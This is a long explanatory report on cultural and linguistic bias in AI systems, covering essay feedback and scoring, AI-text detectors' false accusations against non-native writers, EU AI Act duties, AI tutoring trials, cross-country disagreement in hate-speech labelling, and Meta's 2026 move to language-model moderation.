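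More grammar comments for a language learner seem defensible if they don't replace comments on the argument. The prompt included an instruction to address the student's needs, and a language learner may want more help with grammar. But she needs to learn how to argue as much as anyone else, and you can't tell from a label whether her essay has a grammar problem.

The study is a simulation with older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and no pupils read the comments. Names associated with particular groups, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that explicit gender cues also changed feedback more than implicit ones. A program that sees only the essay therefore seems safer than one that also receives ethnicity and language status from school records.

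### Marks and first languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) looked for similar differences in marks. Gayed tuned an open model, Gemma 3, on 480 scored essays and used it to mark 12,100 others. These came from TOEFL, an English test widely used in university admissions, with 1,100 written by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band. The model's band matched theirs for 77.8% of the essays and differed by two bands for only two essays.

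Within every band, the model scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points in the low band and about 0.3 points in the medium and high bands. Even gaps this small can change the result for an essay near a boundary. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model moved 48% of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

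This could be bias, but it could also come from the width of the bands. The high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0. If most German speakers in it deserved a 5 and most Japanese speakers a 4, an unbiased model would also give the German speakers higher scores. Gayed does not settle which explanation is right.

The bands seem to explain at least part of the gap. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Ranking all 11 languages by this share gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands (the rank correlation is about 0.96). Groups with more essays in the high band probably also have better essays within each band. The original half-point human scores would show how much bias remains, but the public data contain only the bands. Those scores could also be biased, since human raters may mark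 down unfamiliar ways of organising an essay too.

An uneven mix of languages in the training data doesn't seem to explain the gap. Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group, and the model still scored them below average for their band.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) compared a model's marks with its guesses about each writer's background. The model made larger scoring errors for non-native writers than for native writers when it guessed the writer's language background correctly, but not when it guessed wrong. The model may have been reacting to the background itself, but essays that make the author's background obvious probably also contain more unusual wording, which could make them harder for any reader to mark.

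### False accusations of cheating

The worst mistake for Amina might be a false accusation that AI wrote her essay. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) first drew wide attention to this risk. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays written by people. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

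Many detectors of the time relied on *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model can predict a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the word choice, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. Learners could therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by using AI to improve their word choice.

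This doesn't happen in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English result.

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake unassisted English writing for AI writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested one detector, Pangram, on 5,000 scientific abstracts treated as human-written, and it wrongly flagged only one abstract. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on admissions essays written before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results,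 so a school's settings strongly affect how often it wrongly flags students.

Many other detectors are much worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems were more likely to label English learners' essays as machine-written. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Dialects could cause similar problems, so *BAID* (2025) includes African American English and Singaporean English in its tests.

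In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public AI-text detectors on academic documents that non-native writers of English wrote before ChatGPT. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of the documents were wrongly flagged. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show bias against learners. A detector that flags everything, for example, is useless for native writers too.

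They also compared the documents with versions that native speakers had edited by hand. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The detectors' results evidently depend on style as well as on who wrote the text. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

Even the best detectors can also flag learners who use AI only to polish their own work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, and the study didn't test multilingual writers separately. It is also debatable whether these flags are errors,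 since AI had changed the text. They become unfair when a school permits AI help with language but treats any flag as proof that AI wrote the whole essay.

Pupils who write in languages the detectors don't support may be worse off still. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, notes that Turnitin's detector supports seven languages, but not Kazakh or Urdu. A school could instead download a free detector trained on English. Ozaman tested five of these on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT's release. One, Desklib, flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays as AI-written. Another flagged nothing, not even text that AI had written.

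Even a much lower error rate would cause many false accusations. The detector Fakespot wrongly flagged 25.5% of all the human passages and caught about 36% of the AI-written ones. If pupils handed in 1,000 essays and AI had written 50 of them, Fakespot would flag about 242 human-written essays and 18 AI-written ones, so 93% of the accusations would be false.

Fakespot flagged 9 of 33 human passages that Ozaman had checked and found sound, so poor text quality doesn't explain the false alarms, although some other human passages were cut off or read like machine translation. The Kazakh language doesn't explain them either, because a detector that Ozaman built for it flagged only 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text from AI models whose output it had trained on. However, Ozaman chose the detector's final settings while looking at the test results.

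### What European law requires

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists several high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. This would normally cover a program that marks essays or an AI tutor that evaluates pupils to choose their next lesson, but not a chatbot that only explains fractions. Systems that check homework for prohibited behaviour are harder to classify, because the Act refers to tests. A listed system can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task.

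Under the Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. They must also use data that reflects the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system. This rule is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring cultural alignment, and could apply to a marking program tuned on one country's essays and sold in another.

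These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### Is an imperfect tutor better than none?

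Where teachers are scarce, an AI tutor with some American habits may still be much better than no tutor. That depends on how much it helps pupils learn, and there is still little evidence on this. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes tutors already in use, including Rori, which teaches maths through WhatsApp, but notes that very few have been extensively evaluated. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of research on AI in maths teaching, includes a study by Bastani and colleagues of 943 secondary pupils in Turkey. The study's overall effect was 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

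Even a trial in a poorer country may not show how much local adaptation matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes a randomised trial that Google's LearnLM team ran in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils enrolled. For eight weeks, some classes used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons, while the others had standard lessons. This design tested the tool as a whole, without separately testing its fit with local culture.

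Comparing results from different countries can't fill that gap. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in the United Kingdom. Those who had help from LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The trial in Sierra Leone compared AI tutoring with ordinary lessons instead, so the two trials' results could differ for many reasons besides culture. Finding the effect of adaptation would require randomly assigning classes in the same country to a localised or an unlocalised version of the same tutor.

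The argument that an imperfect tutor is better than none seems strong for maths practice, as long as the tutor helps pupils learn. A cultural drop of about two points would then probably matter little. The argument is weaker in history or ethics, where a tutor can teach one country's assumptions as if they were universal. It hardly applies to detectors, because a school can choose not to accuse pupils on the basis of an unreliable detector.

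### Who decides what culture a curriculum has?

Somebody has to decide what a tutor should adapt to, even if it adapts well. Karim and colleagues chose the details for their Pakistani problems from websites, blogs and Wikipedia, relying partly on their own experience of the country. Sai bhaji comes from Sindh, the province that includes Karachi, so Amina would probably recognise it. A pupil in Peshawar might not, although both have the same country label.

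Local material also isn't always what pupils need. Someone preparing for TOEFL wants to learn what its examiners reward, even if her own school teaches a different way to organise an essay. Schools are also partly meant to teach children about places and customs they don't know. A tutor that gave Amina only Pakistani examples would limit her education too.

If nobody makes these choices deliberately, the developer's training data and defaults determine them. It seems better to leave them to whoever is publicly responsible for the syllabus, and to let teachers change the examples for their own classes. Parents can read a syllabus and object to it, which they can't do with a model's training data. But if a national syllabus leaves out a minority's language or history, a tutor that follows it closely will too.

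## Why do judgments of harmful content differ between cultures, and whose do models follow?

A social media platform often makes a single decision about a post that people in many countries will see. When researchers asked people in five countries to judge the same posts or memes, the majorities in all five agreed on only about half of them. The best models in those studies matched American judgments most closely. People within each country also disagreed a great deal, which makes a local standard harder to define.

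### From a written rule to a decision

Moderation starts with a written policy. Meta's policy on hateful conduct, for example, designates certain words as slurs but allows people to use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way", according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). In the older method of automating a policy, annotators use it to label thousands of posts, and a developer trains a classifier (a program that sorts posts into categories) to reproduce their labels. In the newer method, the developer puts the policy into a prompt and a language model judges each post. Either method produces a verdict or a score, and the platform's settings determine whether the post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer.

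Developers can also combine the two methods. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration and then trained much smaller classifiers on those labels. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, while human labels for 5,000 of the comments cost $416.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, it flagged 30.2% of the comments. When they split the question in two (does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively?), it flagged 21.8%. The single question produced 39% more flags on the same comments.

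Culture matters at every step because the meaning of a post often depends on things it doesn't state. For example, a slur for gay men is also a British slang word for cigarettes. Targets of hatred can be local too. CECA is a trade agreement, but in Singapore it also comes up in hostile comments about Indian professionals admitted under it. They are one of eleven groups that Ferrara (2026) tracked in Singaporean comments in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*. Ferrara also lists a local incident in 2025 involving a parcel of pork at a mosque. A joke about it might contain no slur or threat, and a reader who didn't know that Islam forbids pork would miss the insult.

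Some posts make sense only to people who know a piece of history. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025), in *Multi3Hate*, showed people in five countries a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. Germany was the only one of the five countries where a majority labelled the meme as hate speech.

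### A reclaimed slur removed and a local insult left up

A Brazilian case shows how a platform can remove a post that its rules allow. An Instagram user posted photographs of older lesbian couples with a caption about earlier generations of women, whose relationships others had dismissed as friendships. It included the phrase "Toda sapatão é uma potência", which OutFront Magazine translates as "Every dyke is a force" or "Every lesbian is powerful". *Sapatão* has a history as a slur in Brazil, but many lesbians now use it with pride. Meta removed the post as hateful conduct. The user appealed, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal, as The Advocate reported.

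Meta's written policy already contained the right exception, but the word on its own matches a list of slurs, and only the photographs and the rest of the caption show that the exception applies. The Oversight Board found that Meta had repeatedly made errors with this exception and with carousels, which are posts that contain several images. In an earlier case, Meta had removed a 2021 post from an account about queer life in Arabic culture that showed Arabic words people use to insult effeminate men.

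The opposite error, leaving up an insult, can start with how annotators label comments. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset labelled by annotators from five countries. One English comment in it complains about special treatment for "abbos", a derogatory term for Aboriginal Australians. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled the comment hateful, but majorities in the United States and Singapore didn't.

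A classifier trained on the American labels would leave this comment up in Australia, and testing it against those labels wouldn't reveal the error. The system that copied community A's labels in the earlier example had the same problem.

Local labels don't always solve this. Another comment in CREHate accuses Malays of being "holier than thou". Most Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but most annotators from Singapore, where Malays are a minority, didn't. A national majority may consist mostly of people the comment doesn't target.

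### The same posts in five countries

CREHate contains 1,580 English posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 from an existing dataset that mainly reflects North America. They collected the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, after asking people in those countries which groups often faced hatred and which words people used for those groups. Five annotators from each of these four countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority view in each country became that country's label.

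All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Pairs of countries further apart on an established index of cultural distance tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs). On average, pairs agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the older dataset but 76.2% of the newly collected ones, which depended more on local knowledge.

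Bui and colleagues used a similar method for languages other than English. They took 300 English memes, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the memes in their own language. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). On memes about transgender people, the American and Chinese majorities agreed only 42% of the time, but this was one of 15 topics, so it covers few memes.

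These figures overstate how often countries would disagree about posts in an ordinary feed. The researchers chose collections in which roughly half the items were hateful, whereas most of what people post is harmless by any country's standard. The figures are more relevant to posts that users have reported or a filter has flagged.

### Is the disagreement just noise?

Careless annotators could also produce different labels in different countries. To check for this, both studies ignored nationality and, for each post, drew two random groups of five labels from the whole pool. They counted how often the two groups' majority labels matched, and repeated this tens of thousands of times.

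| | Average agreement, random groups | Average agreement, pairs of countries | Lowest agreement, pair of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate (posts) | 81% | 79% | 74% (Singapore and South Africa) |
| Multi3Hate (memes) | 79% | 74% | 67% (United States and India) |

Countries disagree with each other more than random groups do, and the difference is statistically significant but small on average. Two countries disagreed on about 21 of every 100 posts in CREHate, and two random groups disagreed on about 19. Most of the disagreement behind the 56.2% figure would therefore have appeared between random groups too. Nationality seems to matter much more for the United States and India, which disagreed on 33 of every 100 memes, compared with 21 for random groups.

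Some of the remaining gap may come from recruitment. Lee and colleagues used a different platform for Singapore than for the other countries, and the two country pairs with the lowest agreement both include Singapore. Annotators in Singapore and South Africa also agreed least among themselves. The majority view of five people is less stable when they are divided, so these two countries would match others less often even if their norms were the same.

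However, some of the disagreement between random groups may itself be cultural. If Americans and Singaporeans disagree about a post, a group that mixes them will be split, and two such groups will often reach different majorities. A better comparison would use two separate panels from the same country, which neither study had.

Vague instructions are another possible cause, and the German TikTok study provides good evidence that they matter. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, or κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

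κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call half the posts hateful, they will agree on about 50% by chance. If they agree on 71%, κ is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators a single question about anti-immigrant comments, and agreement was only 0.175 on a version of κ for several annotators. When they used two separate questions instead, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a closely related measure. A qualification test, after which six of the eight recruits remained, may also have contributed to the increase.

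Even with better instructions, annotators still disagreed a lot, mostly on questions of judgment. Agreement was 0.57 to 0.59 on whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, but 0.43 to 0.49 on whether it portrayed them negatively. On the most contested topics, pairs of annotators agreed only 56% to 69% of the time. All of them were proficient German speakers reading German comments, so neither language nor confusing guidelines seems to fully explain the disagreement.

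To find out why countries disagreed about individual posts, two members of Lee's team coded 400 of them by the cause of disagreement. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal views on divisive issues, and the rest to careless labelling and missing information. Sarcasm can depend on culture, but people from the same place also misread it.

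Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries had labelled memes differently. Nearly 85% of the reasons they gave fell under themes that are probably cultural, such as sensitivity about minorities, social norms, political history and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Ambiguity accounted for 10.3% and language errors for 5.2%. The 85% is probably too high, because asking people with ties to both countries why the two disagree invites cultural answers. Overall, the evidence supports a real effect of culture, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

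### How national is a national standard?

*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) compares individual annotators in the CREHate data instead of national majorities, and finds that pairs of Singaporeans agreed less often than pairs of one Singaporean and one American. This can happen when one country is more divided than the other.

Suppose that 60% of Singaporeans and 90% of Americans find a post hateful. Two randomly chosen people give the same label if both call it hateful or both call it acceptable:

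Two Singaporeans: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A Singaporean and an American: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The two Singaporeans agree less often even though they share a country. The official "Singaporean" label for this post would also be unreliable, because a panel of five Singaporeans would call it hateful only 68% of the time, and a different panel could easily give it the opposite label.

A national label is therefore more like the result of a small poll than a rule that everyone in the country follows. It can still be useful. If 90% of Australians and 30% of Americans recognise a word as a slur, a platform should know about that difference, even though people within each country disagree. But if a post divides Singaporeans evenly, a platform can't keep a promise to apply "Singapore's standard" to it, because there is no such standard for that post.

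Cai and Zafarani built a model that predicted how each annotator would label a post, using the post and combinations of the annotator's characteristics, such as country, religion and sex. It was right 77.4% of the time. When they removed the part that represented the annotator, accuracy fell only to 76.2%, so these details added little to what the model could predict from the post alone.

In a separate test, adding people's backgrounds to a language model's prompt didn't improve its accuracy (57.2% without them and 56.8% with them), but adding their past labels raised it to 61.5%. Past labels seem to predict what someone will call hateful better than nationality or religion does, at least for this model. Cai and Zafarani are unsure whether their method captures culture. When they inserted different groups into a hostile phrase, the method predicted that women would be more offended than men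 whether the target was women or men.

Members of a targeted group can also read the same post differently, which partly explains the low agreement that Chance and colleagues found on reclaimed slurs. One post mentioned women who wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade*, and another thought the post was nonsense. Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory, but even then it was only between 0.19 and 0.33, depending on the slur.

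### Whose judgments do models match?

Lee and colleagues had five models label the CREHate posts and compared the models' labels with each country's. The table shows the percentage that matched.

| Model | US | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
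| Flan-T5-XXL | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

In this test, GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched American labels best, British labels next and Singaporean labels worst. GPT-3.5 matched British labels best and Singaporean labels better than American ones, while Orca 2 and Flan-T5 showed only tiny differences between countries. On average, GPT-4's labels matched those of the five countries 78.2% of the time, almost the same as the average agreement between two countries.

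Noisy labels don't fully explain GPT-4's weaker match with Singaporean labels. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, it matched 95.3% of the American labels but only 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. The two sets of posts aren't identical, so the Singaporean set could be harder. *CALM* (2026) tests a method for adapting models to a culture, also using posts with unanimous national labels.

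Models lean more strongly toward American judgments on memes. Bui and colleagues tested five large models on memes in five languages, with and without the caption in the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and prompt, the model matched American labels best. On the English memes, GPT-4o agreed with 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones.

Differences in strictness may partly explain this. American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, the lowest share among the five countries, compared with 60% for Indian annotators and 63% for Chinese annotators. A model that was reluctant to call anything hateful would tend to match the Americans best, whatever it had learned about American culture. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

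Telling a model which country to judge for didn't help in either study. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether posts were hateful "in Singapore", its match with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Bui and colleagues found that adding the country generally reduced the match, and that writing the prompt in the local language made little difference for GPT-4o. Arif and colleagues found that naming the country did help with etiquette. A likely reason is that many guides describe how Indonesians open presents, but few texts record which sarcastic comments Singaporeans find hateful.

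A tool can also take an outsider's view of a group within one country. Chance and colleagues compared annotators' judgments with those of Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for attacks on people's identity. Their annotators had judged each post both as an insider's and as an outsider's, so the researchers measured the average gap for each case:

gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

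For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' when the author was not Black (a gap of 0.14) than when the author was Black (0.42). Perspective scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher, and it gave a high score to one that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname.

This result doesn't apply to every slur. For the slur against gay men, the gap was about 0.3 under either assumption, and for the slur against women, it was slightly smaller when the author was a woman. Some errors had nothing to do with the author's identity. For a post in British slang about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it.

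### Errors from translating before judging

A platform that lacks a good classifier for Arabic might translate posts into English and judge the translation. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, using memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They translated each caption into the other five languages with Google Translate, left the image unchanged and gave the memes to seven general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. All seven did best on the original captions.

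In one Arabic meme, a person reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. The caption literally means "You made me hate girls". According to Wang and colleagues, Arabic speakers would understand it as harmless frustration, much like "you've put me off dating". The literal English looks like hatred of a protected group, so a model that relies on it labels the meme hateful. Translation can also hide real hate. Bengali memes often lost their sarcasm in English, leaving bland sentences that the models did not flag.

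Native speakers gave the Arabic-to-English translations an average of 3.75 out of 4 for meaning. But a translation can be accurate enough for most purposes and still lose the tone that determines whether a joke is hateful.

The experiment probably doesn't isolate this effect completely. Text inside the images stayed in the original language, so a model could be given an English caption alongside Arabic words, which may itself have been confusing. The German dataset has only 179 memes, and they aren't really native, since Bui and colleagues describe the dataset as a German translation of English captions.

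The language of the instructions also changed GPT-4o mini's errors. With English instructions, it wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable Arabic memes and missed 14% of the hateful ones. With Arabic instructions, it wrongly flagged 57% and missed 7%. Wang and colleagues think it reacted to individual sensitive words in Arabic without considering the context. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the acceptable memes but missed at least half of the hateful ones, with instructions in either language.

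Failures across languages don't always come from cultural differences. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) covers 14 languages and finds that linguistic similarity is the best-supported predictor of whether a detector trained in one language works in another. Shared culture also seemed to matter, but the study didn't measure it directly. A detector trained on Spanish may do well in Italian mainly because the words and grammar are similar.

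### The choice of model as a choice of standard

A platform could still get different results from two models that read the same language. Ferrara's audit in Singapore is unusually clear evidence of this. It started with 31 million Facebook, Reddit and YouTube posts and comments from 2025, and found 1.76 million comments in English, Chinese and Malay that mentioned one of the eleven groups.

To choose a labelling model, Ferrara tested eight open models on 211 difficult comments that people had already judged. Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed most closely with the human labels, with a κ of 0.42, while the worst model reached 0.17. Mistral Small found 25% of the hateful comments, and 70% of the comments it flagged were hateful. Gemma 2 found 84%, but only 43% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that Gemma flagged more than five times as many comments as Mistral, so anyone who picks one of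 these models is also deciding, perhaps without realising it, how much speech to remove.

The low scores apply to hard cases. On a separate sample of 89 comments, more representative of the whole collection, Phi-4 agreed with a human judge 95% of the time (κ = 0.91). It did best in English (1.00) and worst in Malay (0.65), though each of the three languages had very few comments. A moderation system can thus score well on a typical sample and still be unreliable on the posts that people disagree about.

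The results for Bangla are worse. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students sorted the comments into six categories: offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. Seventeen models then did the same. The researchers scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the comments in a category and rarely puts other comments there. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 42.4% when told to judge as a politician.

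The prompt gave each model an identity, which shouldn't have affected the labels. But GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled 31% of the comments differently depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist or not a journalist. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, changed fewer than 1% of its labels when the prompt switched from "female" to "not female". It was still inaccurate, with an F1 score of only about 41% for the female identity.

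Part of the difficulty was that the categories overlap. One comment calls for a named official to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of an organisation. The students labelled it as violence, but "offensive" or "harmful" would also fit, and it attacks one man, not a group. Scores improved when Hasan and colleagues used fewer categories, especially when they dropped "offensive". All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, so the study is better evidence that older models were unstable in Bangla than that current ones can't do the task.

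Ferrara's audit also suggests that moderation systems need the most local adaptation in recognising the targets of hate. Phi-4 identified 3,323 hateful comments, and their targets differed by language. English comments attacked a wide range of groups, led by Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Chinese comments focused on Chinese Singaporeans and mainland Chinese, and Malay comments on religion and LGBTQ people. Moral themes varied less, with purity and degradation the most common in all three languages. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association with language to 1 for a complete one, was 0.25 for targets, 0.15 for the kind of threat described and 0.08 for moral themes.

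Ferrara concludes that a detector built around kinds of threat should transfer between languages more easily than one built around particular targets. The order of the three figures is plausible, but translation may have exaggerated the differences between them. Phi-4 processed the Chinese and Malay comments in English machine translation, which could have made their moral tone seem more alike while leaving the names of the targets intact. When people labelled comments in the original language, their labels agreed with those based on the translations at a κ of only 0.56.

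## What has happened as platforms hand moderation to language models?

Social media companies have used automated classifiers for years, but until recently people still made many of the harder decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is now giving much of that work to language models. It says the models make fewer mistakes than people. This may well be true on average, but some of Meta's worst failures have happened in languages that make up too little of the content to affect the average much.

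### The record before 2026

In Myanmar, Facebook left up a great deal of incitement against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The army's violence in 2017 drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and the company accepted that it hadn't done enough. Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. Its translation tool translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of all "kalars", a derogatory word for Muslims, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

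Similar problems came up in Ethiopia during the war that began in Tigray in 2020. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told British lawmakers that the company's safety systems supported only two of the country's six main languages. In November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom Facebook users had attacked by name in posts. His son, who says he reported the posts, is suing Meta in Kenya.

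These were mainly cases of under-removal, but the leaked documents pointed to over-removal in Arabic. Politico reported in 2021 that, according to one document, Facebook's systems for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, because deleting 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on Facebook.

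In 2022, BSR, a consultancy hired by Meta, reviewed the company's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It concluded that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A worker blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, after copying terms from an American sanctions list that included an armed group with a similar name. BSR found biased effects but no intent to favour either side.

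The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua in 2024 and 2025. It relied largely on interviews, so its studies don't provide error rates. Moderators from North Africa described having to judge posts in Arabic dialects from other regions, and users described misspelling words to avoid wrongful removals. Human review was evidently weak in some of these languages, and a language model might do better there because its training data includes more of the dialect than the reviewer has encountered.

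### Meta's change in 2026

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) set out a plan to move to "AI-first enforcement" once the technology had consistently done better than the existing systems in all of Meta's tests. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta says they can also interpret regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. People still write the policies and make the most serious decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also promises appeals for ordinary removed posts but doesn't specify that a person will decide them.

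The 98% figure is less impressive than it may seem because it counts people, not languages. Many people speak several languages. A woman in Peru who posts in Quechua, for example, might count as covered because she also speaks Spanish. A system can also make many mistakes in a language it covers.

The early results Meta published are useful, but they come mostly from areas where culture matters little, so they are poor evidence about whether a model can tell an insult from a joke in Tamil. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%. Even the example meant to illustrate cultural nuance is a fake sporting goods shop, which a model recognised from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web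 address.

Within days, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded in Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in low-resource languages, and expected the models to spare human reviewers from some of the most disturbing material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes can be disastrous in a crisis. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones", and to run regular audits based on actual performance.

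*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. Some later accounts left out the limit to "some categories". For example, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the target as covering content review in general.

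Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the cuts included members of the teams that deal with abuse and manipulation. APC, a network of civil society groups, argues that such cuts are most dangerous in the Global South, where online abuse has already led to persecution offline.

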